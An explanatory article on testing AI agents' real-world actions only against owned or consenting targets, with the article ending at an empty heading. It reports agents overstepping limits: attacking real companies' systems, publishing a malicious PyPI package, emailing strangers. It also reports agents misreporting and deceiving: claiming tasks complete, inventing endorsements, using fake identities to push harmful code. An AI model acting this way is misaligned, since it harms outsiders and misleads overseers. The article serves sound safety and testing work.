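# Consented-target testing: trying out AI agents' actions only on inboxes, webhooks and accounts the tester owns

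## What is consented-target testing, and what is it for?

Consented-target testing is a way of trying out AI agents that can act on the outside world, for example by sending email. During the test, the agent sends real messages over the network, but only to inboxes, web addresses or accounts that the tester owns or whose owners have agreed in advance to take part. The name is descriptive, and Cekura, a company that sells tests for AI agents, documents one version of the practice as "email testing".

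An agent is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools. It needs this kind of testing because its output can trigger actions directly, whereas a person reads a chatbot's text and decides what to do. The blog AI Weirdness describes an agent as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program and tells it to do something. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with a system counting as more of an agent the better it can pursue complex goals with little supervision.

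### From the model's output to the recipient

An office assistant has two tools, `send_email` and `post_webhook`. Its user asks it to send this month's invoice summary to a client and notify the accounting system.

The model inside the assistant can act only by emitting a structured request, called a tool call, which other code carries out, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input. For `send_email`, the input would be the client's address, a subject line and the text. The application around the model reads the call, runs the function and returns a result. OpenAI documents the same loop for its own models, in which the model receives the tool's output and then writes its answer to the user. So what the assistant tells its user about the email may be based only on a line of text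 that the application returned.

The email still has to reach the client's mail server, and some systems first hold it for a person to approve. In one open-source mail service for agents, documented in the code directory pkg.go.dev, a message goes from the agent's request through an optional human hold to a mail server. Mail servers pass messages to one another using a protocol called SMTP, and Klensin (2008) sets out the steps in *RFC 5321*. The sending server looks up which machine takes mail for the client's domain, connects to it, names the sender and the recipients, and transmits the content. If the other machine accepts the message, it replies with the code 250. Klensin calls this a "formal handoff of responsibility", after which the accepting server must either deliver the message or report that it could not. A message may pass through several servers, with a handoff at each.

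A sender can no longer take an email back once it reaches a server that somebody else runs. Until then, an administrator can still delete it from a queue. The recall and undo buttons in mail programs help only in narrow cases. Microsoft offers recall in Outlook only where sender and recipient have work or school accounts in the same organisation and the recipient has not yet opened the message. Personal Outlook.com accounts have no recall, only an "undo send" option that delays sending by up to 30 seconds. Gmail's undo button gives five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. An agent that hands its mail directly to a server gets no such delay unless someone builds one.

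A webhook is a web address where a program receives automatic messages from other programs and may act on them. When the assistant calls `post_webhook`, the application sends data, perhaps an invoice number and an amount, to the accounting system's address. The receiving program may or may not require proof of who is calling. Palo Alto Networks' *n8n and AI Red Teaming Integration*, a guide to testing agents built with the workflow tool n8n, lists a setting that lets the webhook accept requests from any caller, and recommends it only for isolated test environments. The usual alternative is to require a secret value with each request.

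A webhook request can't be taken back once it reaches the receiving program, which then does whatever its owner built it to do. It may book an invoice, start a payment or send emails of its own. Unlike an email, the request doesn't sit unread in a mailbox. The program can act before its reply reaches the caller, and if the connection breaks in between, the caller can't tell whether anything happened.

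### Reading, changing and undoing

Many tool calls carry no such risk. The assistant can read the invoice folder without changing it, but sending the summary causes a side effect, meaning a change outside the test. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or reaching outside its own environment (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without labels is treated as the worst case on all four. The labels are only hints, though, and a tool marked read-only can still delete files.

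`send_email` shows why the labels need care. It adds something without destroying anything, so a rule that requires approval only for destructive actions would allow it without approval. It is also unsafe to repeat, because a second call sends a second email.

Even an action that seems only to read can send private data out, because a request for a web page can carry that data in its address. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded runs of an agent, including 29 in which they could trace a successful attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before any write would have caught 18 of the 29. A rule that also flagged web requests made after the agent had read data would have caught all 29. The runs are few and come from a single, older model, but they make "it only reads" a weak reason for leaving a tool out of a test.

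The same paper sorts actions into five classes by what it would take to undo them. The last column applies these classes to office work.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Reading the invoice folder |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen | Editing a private draft after saving the old version |
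| Compensable | A further action at a known and limited cost | Booking a courier that allows cancellation for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can open a shared folder |
| Irreversible | No action is enough | Emailing the summary to a client |

Researchers disagree about the last row. Waghmare and Sufi count intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible even if someone can delete the stored message, because the outsider may already have read it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) also classifies email as irreversible, because the system running the agent cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction. They study how an agent can adapt when its user changes their mind halfway through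 a task, and a correction may well be enough for that user. A tester should take the stricter view, because for a stranger who receives an invoice summary from a test, the correction is a second unwanted email.

Webhook calls are hard to classify in advance as reversible or irreversible, because their effects depend on the receiving program, which the sender often cannot see. A call might create a mistaken bookkeeping entry, which a counter-entry can cancel, or it might settle a payment, which Zhai and colleagues give as an example of an action nobody can compensate.

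Irreversible tools are not rare. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry of 536 tools, draft labels mark 115 as irreversible and 333 as having no effect. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the labels with AI help and raised 67, lowered six and left 75 unchanged, so 115 may be an undercount.

### Who can be affected

The named recipient is the person most obviously affected, because they have to read the message, work out what it is and perhaps act on it. One stray email is a small burden, but an agent can quickly repeat itself. AI Weirdness describes an agent that sent six emails within a minute.

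The message also makes work for the services that carry it. Klensin's rules require a server that has accepted an email but cannot deliver it to send a failure notice to the return address. If the agent has put someone else's address there, the notice goes to an uninvolved person. Servers may also close the connection to defend themselves against a sender that tries many invalid addresses, which can disrupt legitimate mail from the same sender.

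Bystanders are the hardest group to foresee. One address may reach a whole mailing list, and a blind copy goes to someone the visible header does not name. A text can also harm a person who never receives it, as when an agent published an angry blog post about Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer who had blocked it from a software project. Shavit and colleagues use "third parties" for anyone the agent deals with besides its developer, deployer and user. For testing, it is more useful to define a third party more narrowly, as a person or organisation that an action affects and that has not agreed to the test.

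### The two conditions

In consented-target testing, an AI agent takes a real action, and everyone the action reaches has agreed to it. That includes the mail provider, whose terms have to allow the traffic. It differs from testing with simulated tools, which return plausible answers but deliver nothing. Without the agreement, the test would be an experiment on strangers, as some security evaluations were in 2026 when they reached real companies.

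A target is the inbox, address, account or system that an action reaches. The scope is the list of targets and actions the test permits, which the tester writes down in advance. An action aimed at anything else is a misdirected action, whether or not the message gets through.

The safest consented target is an owned target, which the tester controls and nobody else can claim, read or be disturbed by. A new mailbox on the tester's own domain can qualify, but a volunteer's inbox does not, even if the volunteer is a colleague who has agreed. The volunteer still has to read or delete the test messages, and forwarding rules may send them to people who have not consented. The inbox also contains messages from other people, and the volunteer cannot agree on the senders' behalf to give an agent access to those messages. The volunteer's consent covers only a particular test, so the tester has to ask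 again before adding a tool or sending many more messages.

To test an agent that sends the first email, Cekura's service creates a real email address for that run, receives what the agent sends and generates the replies. The address is a consented target, but it belongs to Cekura rather than the customer running the test. The agent's emails disturb nobody, but Cekura can read them.

### What a test of the office assistant must find out

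To test the assistant, the tester replaces the client's address in the contact list with that of a mailbox the tester owns, and the accounting system's web address with one on the tester's own server. These receivers record what the agent's actions delivered. The request stays the same. The test should then establish whether the assistant sent the summary to the right recipient, with the right content, and only once, and whether it told its user the truth about it.

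The transcript, the record of the model's messages, tool calls and results, may not be enough to answer these questions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the state of the world after the run. An agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database has no reservation. Salesforce makes the same point with a refund, which a tester verifies by checking the billing system for both the refund and any unwanted changes.

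An AI agent's email can go to the wrong person or carry the wrong content. Nylas' *Restrict AI agent email recipients*, a guide from a company that sells email connections to developers, lists how agents come to write to the wrong person. The model makes up an address, takes one that an attacker has planted in a forwarded thread, or replies to a whole list because the prompt said "reply all". A careful reader of the transcript can spot a made-up address, but can't see a blind copy that the application adds after the tool call, or that the first mail server filled in an incomplete address, which Klensin permits. The reader can also miss a wrong attachment, because if the call contains only the file's name, the file itself may be last month's.

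It is even harder to tell from a transcript whether the email went out only once. If the receiving server accepts the message but confirms it too late, the sending server treats the attempt as failed and sends the message again. The transcript shows one successful call, but the client has two copies. Messages can also be lost. Klensin notes that some servers accept a message and then drop it without telling the sender, which the standard allows but describes as extremely dangerous. The assistant then reports the email as "sent" because the server accepted it, even though it never arrived.

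Checking whether an assistant reports truthfully therefore means comparing its last message with what the receiver holds. Jackson and Khan, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, give an example of a report that was wrong even though all the code ran cleanly and no error warned the reader. They built an agent to analyse rental listings and asked it whether prices differed between New York's boroughs. The agent never looked up how many listings each borough had, ran its statistical test with an invented sample size of five, and presented the meaningless result with full confidence.

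The transcript is still useful. An empty mailbox shows that something failed, but only the tool call shows whether the agent wrote to the wrong address or never wrote at all. The UK's AI Security Institute reads transcripts alongside its scores partly because bugs in a test can stop an agent from doing what it is able to do. A tester who finds nothing at the receiver should suspect the test setup before blaming the agent.

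One run is also not enough, since the same agent may handle a task well today and badly tomorrow. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). An office assistant that writes to clients every day has to succeed repeatedly, and measuring how reliably it does so can take dozens of runs. If those runs used a real client's address, each one would send the client another invoice summary.

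## What has happened when agents under test reached outsiders?

In late 2025, agents in a public experiment sent unsolicited emails to strangers. In 2026, agents taking security tests broke into real companies' systems, and some tried to deceive real people. The emails did much less damage, but they are closest to the office assistant case because the agents that sent them had ordinary mail accounts and harmless instructions.

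### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage has run an experiment called the AI Village in public since April 2025. Each agent has a Gmail account and a computer with open internet access, and the agents talk in a group chat. The organisers set a goal, usually a new one every week, and rarely intervene after that, as co-creator Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*.

In autumn 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty. An agent built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and several agents set out to promote it to NGOs. Another goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which the agents advertised to game journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that within two weeks, four of Anthropic's Claude models had tried to send about 300 emails. The game campaign alone involved more than 120 messages, according to AI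 Digest, the project's website.

The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. The number was low only by luck, since a made-up address may belong to somebody. Tekofsky first wrote that the agents "sent" the emails and later changed this to "attempted to send".

Most of the emails contained errors, and some of the errors grew from one message to the next. Only one NGO, the charity Heifer International, answered the poverty campaign, and two people there separately turned the tool down. One agent nevertheless told the others that Heifer had validated the tool, and over tens of emails this became a claim that the charity was deploying it worldwide. The agents therefore affected Heifer both by writing to it and by making false claims about it to other organisations. In the game campaign, most of the agents began accurately but started inventing facts,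 including user numbers and testimonials, after about five to ten emails, which a tester who sends one message to one owned inbox would miss.

Other developers' models wrote too few emails for a comparison. Tekofsky counts seven from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all truthful, and seven from OpenAI's GPT-5, which contained the same kind of invented endorsements as Claude's.

In December the agents' assigned goal led them to contact strangers. The organisers asked them to perform as many random acts of kindness as possible, for a variety of people, and to count an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. The agents sent hundreds of unsolicited thank-you emails in five days, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). An AI model wrote that summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.

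One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Willison (2025) reconstructed what happened from the project's public logs. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and typed the message over several sessions. After clicking "send", it checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59 and declared the act complete, although the goal had required Pike's confirmation.

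Pike responded furiously on social media. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop" to the thank-you email he received. A third developer, Dan Abramov, asked the agents to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness.

Willison argues that the fault lay in letting agents write to strangers without a person reviewing the messages first. The errors in the emails are beside the point, in Willison's view, because agents were bound to make some. Binksmith replied that the project studies how well agents handle real tasks, such as organising an event, which requires contact with the real world. Binksmith thinks the emails wasted very little of anyone's time, but that the organisers should have acted sooner, when the agents began writing to NGOs. This last point is hard to dispute, because the organisers had published the story of the 300 emails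 a month before the December goal.

The organisers first told the agents not to send unsolicited email. The agents then began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and the organisers had to forbid those too. Willison at first thought it would have been better to disable the mail accounts, but then realised that an agent with an open browser can register for free webmail elsewhere.

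By mid-2026 the agents had to request a person's approval before contacting anyone who had not written to them first. Binksmith writes that the organisers approve a message only if it offers the recipient substantial value, because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. The rule still depends on the agent asking for approval and accepting a refusal.

In May 2026, Willison (2026) criticised an experiment similar to the AI Village. Its agent repeatedly sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes, and also took up police time.

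### The security tests built by Irregular

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests AI models for their developers before release. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers run these tests without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the model can do.

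In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own past test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in six runs, which had affected three organisations. In September, Anthropic (2026) raised the count to four incidents in seven runs. All of them took place in tests that Irregular had built.

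The company had missed the fourth incident because its July search, which relied on AI agents, overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to security. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is fairly good evidence that the count is complete, though it depends on an AI model's ability to recognise an incident.

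#### A fictional name that was real

The largest group of cases began when Irregular's engineers made up a medium-sized company and built its network to test whether a model could help a malicious employee get at the company's data. They usually check that such a name is free, but Irregular admits in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that this time they missed a little-known real domain with the same name.

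Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. In four runs, it had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and gained access to several hundred rows of data from a live database. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason.

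An OpenAI model made the same mistake. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that the model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular found no damage beyond the site's own data, according to OpenAI (2026).

Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during an exercise run by Irregular whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Sabin reports in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026) that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. Irregular had written in August that it was publishing its account after all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Google's confirmation came about a month later, so any public list of these incidents may be incomplete.

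Less is known about Meta's case. On 5 August the company disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into the systems of an outside service it did not name. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta learned of this from Irregular and promised a full account. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular attributes the case to the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had described, but neither company has said whether the matching name played a part. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and its process for allowing tests with reduced safeguards.

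Adding up the developers' figures could count the same victim more than once, because Irregular writes that several models targeted the same real domain. In one further case, a model ended up on another site with a similar name.

#### A package that anyone could install

In a different exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found that a fictional company's setup instructions for employees included installing a Python package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package under that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, to get the fictional company to install it.

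The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. During that time, 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them. One company's system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

When the model published the package, it was not targeting any of the 15 and had no information that the company existed. A tester can at least compare an email's recipient with a list, but can't do this for a published file because it has no recipient until someone downloads it.

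#### A target that shut down too early

An internal research model at Anthropic was working on a target machine that Irregular's environment was set to switch off after 24 hours. The run lasted longer than that, and when the machine disappeared, the model searched for it, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and mistook some machines at neighbouring network addresses for part of the exercise. They belonged to unrelated organisations, and the model broke into one company's systems. It stopped later, when it recognised a real company's name.

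The model might well have continued. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of the replays. When they changed the instructions to say that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four steps of losing its target every time.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, also partly because it had tried to abort its task and could not. Anthropic found this case only in August and has not yet studied it as closely as the other three. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, is to investigate all four.

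#### Why nobody noticed, and who left the connection open

The affected organisations did not raise the alarm. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time of its July report, and neither had noticed the incident. The testers were also unlikely to find the problem by chance. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually beginning after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's July report gives six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500.

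Even a low rate per run can make an incident likely over a whole testing programme. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, a tester who carries out 10,000 runs has about a 63% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days. Incidents are hard to spot in the log files, because an agent that is supposed to attack something looks suspicious all the time.

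OpenAI and Meta call the open connection a misconfiguration. Anthropic does too, but in July it also described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically do have internet access. If so, the mistake lay in both the companies' agreement and the network settings. Irregular maintains that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, but Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off access entirely.

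Their accounts of the instructions also seem to conflict, but both can be true. Irregular says that the model received the target's name and internal addresses. Anthropic says that none of its four prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where Claude could search for the flag. An agent can be given one target's address without being told that other systems are off limits. Similarly, an office assistant with the client's address in its contact list knows where to send the summary, but it hasn't been told not to email the accountant in last year's thread.

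Irregular also traces the problem to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three July incidents. The matching name explains only one of those incidents, but all three involved the open connection.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the agents it was testing internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent solves a security challenge, and ran seven models on them for a total of 122 runs. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

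In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, or used outside services in ways the test did not permit. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. That is 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent of one another, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

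In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and review code. The project had nothing to do with the test. The agent had searched the web for words related to its task and apparently mistook the project for part of the exercise, according to the institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. It invented several identities to press the project's maintainers to accept the code, and emailed the maintainers under false names. When a member of the public warned that the code was harmful, the agent denied it and used a second invented identity to back up the denial.

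A maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but people still had to examine the code, answer the agent and warn others. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because avoiding harm depended on people being careful and not on a technical barrier.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The agents had been active for three days by then because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

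The agents went outside the permitted limits partly because the task was hard and, in some runs, because a faulty prompt made it appear unsolvable within those limits. But they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, according to OpenAI, but it had no rules for using the open internet.

Anthropic suggested in July that its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. The AISI prompt partly explained this, but the incident still happened. Anthropic later tested the idea by replaying parts of the Mythos 5 package run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when the reminder came three steps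 earlier, and in none without a reminder. A written scope therefore helps, but a run may last for hundreds of steps after the agent has read it.

### What would have prevented these cases

The table separates two remedies: giving the agent only targets that the tester owns, and outbound network control, a rule outside the agent that limits which addresses its machine can reach. The last two columns are judgements based on the published accounts.

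| Case | Who was reached | Why | How it came to light | Would owned targets have prevented it? | Would outbound network control have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, autumn 2025 | NGOs and game journalists | The agents wanted publicity and could email anyone | The organisers examined the emails | Not alone, since the agents chose their own recipients | Only together with a limit on recipients |
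| AI Village, December 2025 | Rob Pike and other developers and educators | The goal asked for kindness to a variety of people | Recipients complained | Not alone, for the same reason | Only together with a limit on recipients |
| Matching name (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | At least one company with the fictional name, and others | A real domain had the same name, and the internet was open by mistake | Anthropic searched its records; Irregular informed the other developers | Probably in most runs, if Irregular had owned the domain | Yes |
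| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | An unnamed outside service | The internet was open by mistake | Irregular informed Meta | Unclear | Yes |
| PyPI package (Anthropic) | 15 systems and one security company's database | The agent published on a real registry | Anthropic searched its records | No | Yes |
| Early shutdown (Anthropic) | Organisations at neighbouring addresses | The target vanished during the run | Anthropic searched its records | Only if the target had also stayed online | Yes |
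| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Outside organisations | The agent could not abort its task | Anthropic found more records in August | Unclear | Yes |
| AISI | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | The internet was open on purpose, without rules for its use | Security monitoring flagged outgoing data | No | Yes, if it had allowed downloads but not accounts, posts or messages |

Owned targets would have helped most in the case of the matching name. If Irregular had registered the domain, a model that looked for the company online would have reached Irregular's own server. Registering it would not have helped with the model that ended up at a similar name.

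In the other security tests, the testers had built their own target, but the agent went elsewhere because the target had shut down or because a public website seemed to offer a way in. An office assistant could do the same on a smaller scale. If a wrong setting makes the tester's mailbox reject the invoice summary, the assistant may search old emails for another address and write to the real client.

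Blocking the network would have stopped Irregular's cases, and Anthropic believes that none of its four would have happened in properly isolated environments. Network blocking is less effective against unwanted email. The AI Village agents wrote their messages in Gmail, so their computers connected to Google whether the recipient was a colleague in the experiment or Rob Pike. A network rule that allows Gmail therefore allows email to either recipient. To limit an email agent to owned targets, the tester also has to make the mail system refuse every recipient outside the scope.

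## Why does the recipient's consent matter morally?

Suppose the person testing the office assistant leaves the client's real address in the contact list. The test benefits the tester and the assistant's future users, but not the client, who already gets a monthly summary from a person. The tester can't promise that the email will be harmless, because the test is meant to find out what the assistant sends. The client has to work out which of two summaries is right, and may pay the wrong amount. They can't refuse, because the email arrives before they know there is a test. The tester also can't easily make up for the trouble afterwards without knowing how long it took to sort out or who else read the email.

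A tester who acts without consent risks the recipient's time and money for a benefit the recipient doesn't share. Asking first lets them weigh the nuisance, set conditions or decline.

A test email exists only so that somebody can see what happens. In other respects, it seems to resemble much ordinary business email. A salesperson's first message is also unsolicited and serves the sender, and a new employee's first invoice may well contain mistakes. But the employee sends the invoice only because the client owes money.

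### Principles from research ethics

*The Belmont Report*, written by a US national commission in 1979, draws a similar distinction in medicine and became the basis of American rules on research with people. Treatment aims to help a particular patient and has a reasonable chance of success, while research tests a hypothesis to learn something general. An activity with any element of research should be reviewed to protect the people involved.

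The commission based its guidance on three principles. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted them to research on computers and networks and added a fourth. The last column shows how they apply to the invoice email.

| Principle | Meaning | Applied to the client |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | People decide for themselves whether to take part | The tester asks before the agent writes |
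| Beneficence | Avoid harm, and weigh the remaining risks against the benefits | The tester uses an owned mailbox if it answers the same question |
| Justice | Share burdens and benefits fairly | The tester does not pick the client just because the address is at hand |
| Respect for law and public interest | Check the law, be open about methods and answer for the results | The tester says who is responsible and how to complain |

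*The Menlo Report* also extends respect to people whom a study affects without studying them. This matters for agents because the tester is studying the assistant and may not think of the client as part of the experiment. Dittrich and colleagues recommend asking whether an activity could harm people, rather than whether it formally counts as research on human subjects.

Neither document settles the matter for a company testing a product. Such a test might not aim to produce general knowledge, and the Belmont commission expressly declined to make policy on social experiments. The principles are still useful moral guidance, because the client loses the same ten minutes whether the sender is a university or a software company.

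Under the American rules that *The Menlo Report* describes, an ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research would be impractical without the waiver, and the subjects get an explanation afterwards where appropriate. In the following three cases, researchers involved outsiders without asking them, and each team thought it had good reasons.

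### Faulty patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on many of the world's computers and other devices. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, by emailing it to the developers, who review it before a maintainer accepts it. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a malicious contributor could get a security flaw through this review.

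Wu and Lu looked for places in the kernel code that were one condition short of being vulnerable. They then wrote three small patches that each fixed a real minor bug but also supplied the missing condition. According to their *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), they planned to wait until a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, then immediately point out the flaw and send a correct version. The faulty patches never entered the kernel.

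In their defence, the researchers pointed to these precautions and to their aim of making open-source software safer. They argued that they were studying a process rather than individuals, and their university's ethics board agreed that this was not research on human subjects. They admitted wasting the maintainers' time, but said they had kept each patch under five lines to limit the waste. They wrote in the University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew about the study would have been watching for bad patches.

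The conference that had accepted the paper eventually rejected this defence. Its programme committee (IEEE S&P, 2021) could not agree on whether the work was research on human subjects, but had no doubt that it had violated the developers' autonomy. The committee also believed that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have had at least as much scientific value, with far less potential for harm. It did not treat the ethics board's ruling as decisive, partly because the researchers had applied only after the paper was accepted and had told the board too little about the experiment.

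The study was also unconvincing as science. The committee found that the developers had rejected the three faulty patches for various reasons, not necessarily because of the planted flaws, and that the paper's account of them was misleading in places. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they did not want to benefit from an improperly conducted study.

By then the affair involved much more than three short patches. In April 2021, the same group submitted new patches from another project, which the university later described as well-meant but poor. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing, and developers re-examined 435 earlier contributions. They found 349 correct and 39 in need of fixing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 developers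 helped, according to a message from Kroah-Hartman quoted in TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

The experiment was only partly to blame for that work, since the later patches triggered the review and some of the old contributions were faulty. But the experiment had given the developers a reason to doubt the group's good faith, and they could remove that doubt only by checking everything.

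### Questions about privacy law

In 2021, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, of Princeton and Radboud universities, studied how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy laws, which let people ask a company what data it holds about them. An automated system searched each website for the right contact address and gave the address a confidence score. The system sent a message describing the study if the score was high, and could send several emails that appeared to come from ordinary users if it was even higher.

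The team compared this to the "secret shopper" method, in which a researcher poses as a customer to see how a business really behaves. Princeton's ethics board had ruled that the study did not involve human subjects. The researchers also knew of no bad consequences for a website that ignored the email.

The emails in Princeton's privacy study asked for a reply within 45 days and did not mention Princeton or a study, so some recipients feared a regulator or a lawsuit, as MediaPost reports in *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Recipients were free to ignore the email, but that freedom means little to someone who thinks they face a legal deadline. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* that the study may also have harmed the public by making it harder for real people to use their rights.

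Mayer, who led the study, apologised and took responsibility. The team stopped sending emails on 15 December 2021 and deleted all the responses at the end of the month. It also wrote to the recipients again to tell them to disregard the earlier message. This gave them another email to read, as a correction to a mistaken invoice summary would.

Of the three cases, this one is closest to the office assistant. An automated system picked the addresses and sent routine business questions, and nobody meant any harm. The researchers had checked the system's accuracy and warned on their website that some messages might go to the wrong place, but they underestimated how the emails would look to someone who did not know where they came from.

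### AI comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich used deltas to measure how persuasive AI models are. Over about four months, their accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

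Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A separate bot read users' profiles to help tailor the arguments, as Vice reports in *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind Control Experiment on Reddit*. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, in spring 2025.

The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and apologised. But they maintained that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They also said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. The university partly supported them at first. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and the insights important, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts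 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The moderators objected that the researchers had not asked them first and had manipulated people rather than observing them. They had cooperated with other studies and said they were happy to help researchers who came to them beforehand. As an alternative, they pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried about the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people.

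Within days the university announced that the results would not be published. Reddit's chief lawyer was considering legal action, as 404 Media reports in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

A tester's colleague can approve each message before the agent sends it, but can't consent on the recipient's behalf. Such approval catches obvious mistakes, and the AI Village eventually relied on it. But the Zurich researchers approved comments that the recipients found deeply offensive.

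### Who needs to be unaware of the test

The researchers in Minnesota and Zurich had a serious argument for secrecy. They wanted to know how people react, and people react differently when they know about an experiment. The Princeton study also looked at what recipients would do.

The office assistant's tester, by contrast, wants to know what the agent does. The agent may need to be unaware of the test, but it makes no difference whether the recipient knows, or whether there is a human recipient at all. An exception to consent requires that asking would ruin the experiment, and the tester can't claim that here. The Belmont commission warned researchers to distinguish cases in which disclosure would invalidate a study from cases in which it would merely inconvenience them.

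### What consent looks like in practice

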